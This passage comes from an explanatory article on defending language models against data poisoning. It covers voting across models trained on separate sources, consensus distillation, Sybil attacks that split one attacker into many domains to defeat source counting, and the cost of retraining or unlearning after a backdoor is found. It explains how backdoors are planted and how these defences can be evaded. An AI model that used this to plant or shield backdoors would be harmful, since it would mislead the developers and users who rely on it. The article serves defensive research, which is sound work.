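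A guarantee that an answer won't become a particular harmful one can withstand many more corrupted models than a guarantee that it won't change at all. In the 70 to 31 vote, an attacker needs to corrupt 20 models to make the second-placed answer win, but 36 to make an answer win that no model had chosen, because that answer must overtake both of the others.

Ghitu and Wicker report guarantees against particular harmful tool calls by an agent when an attacker changes up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests, having a group of models vote cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Training takes little more compute than usual, but running every model for each answer still takes a lot. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees.

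Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, remove the running cost by training a single model on the group's agreed answers. They fine-tune one "teacher" model on each source's data, starting from the same base model. The teachers then jointly write new answers to the prompts in the data, and a fresh "student" learns from those. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next word v is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

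score(v) = the smallest value, over all teachers i, of πᵢ(v)

Suppose a poisoned teacher gives "Eagle" a 90% chance of being the first word and "The" 10%, while a clean teacher gives them 1% and 99%. Taking the lower probability for each word gives scores of 1% and 10%, which become 9% and 91% after rescaling to add up to 100%. Averaging the two teachers would have given "Eagle" about 45%.

In one experiment, two models trained on different sources learned to begin answers with different words, and both learned to end with a joke. Narang and colleagues report that the method suppressed the opening words and kept the jokes. It also suppressed animal preferences that the sources had passed on through subliminal learning. The method assumes that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one harmful behaviour. A skill that only one honest source teaches may therefore be suppressed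 too, although looser versions of the method require agreement among only some of the models.

Both methods leave the pretrained model unchanged. If it already has a backdoor from a poisoned web page, every voter or teacher starts with that backdoor, and they may all give the attacker's answer.

### One attacker with many names

All of these methods count sources, so an attacker can defeat them by pretending to be many sources. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. In the 70 to 31 vote, an attacker who knows how the developer assigns websites to models needs only 20 domain names, chosen so that each goes to a different model.

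An attacker who chooses names without knowing the assignment does almost as well. If n websites fall at random among k models, the expected number of models with at least one of them is:

k · [1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ]

The Pravda network's 150 or so domains would reach about 78 of 101 models. If the developer's records identified the network as one source, all its articles would go to a single model. Protecting the other 77 would depend entirely on the field for shared origin, and shared origin is one of the easiest things for an attacker to hide.

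Accepting a claim only when several independent sites make it has the same weakness. Requiring more sites raises the attacker's costs, but new domain names are cheap and accounts on unmoderated blogs may be free. The requirement also removes true information that few people publish, such as local news or facts in a language with few websites. Developers can make false identities more expensive by counting only sources with long independent histories, but this also excludes honest newcomers.

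### Removing poison after somebody finds it

Deleting everything from a hostile account or domain doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that material, which costs about as much as the original run. Developers often save copies of a model during training, but restarting from a clean copy still means repeating nearly all the work if the poison is scattered at random through the data. The copy must predate the first poisoned document, and if there are 250 of them, the first will appear on average after 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%. Poison that entered during fine-tuning is much cheaper to remove, because the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

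Partition aggregation also makes removing poisoned data faster. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models at about 20 seconds each, or 6.6 hours in total on one processor. If the data were divided by source, removing a hostile source would take 20 seconds, because only one model would need retraining. But if 250 hostile blogs were scattered across 101 models, about 93 of the models would need retraining, which would save little time.

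A developer who can't afford to retrain may try to train the bad behaviour away. This works best when somebody knows what the attacker planted. Training on targeted examples weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study, but more training on clean tasks didn't remove the one that Boisvert and colleagues tested. Machine unlearning methods are meant to cancel the influence of particular documents without a full retraining. The developer would still need to check that the method had worked, and a test for one known trigger could miss another planted by the same attacker.

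The cleanup also has to cover any models trained on the poisoned model's output, and lineage records can identify those models. People who downloaded the poisoned model will keep using their copies unless they hear about the problem and act on it. Publishing the trigger would let them block it, but would also let anyone else use the backdoor in unfixed copies.
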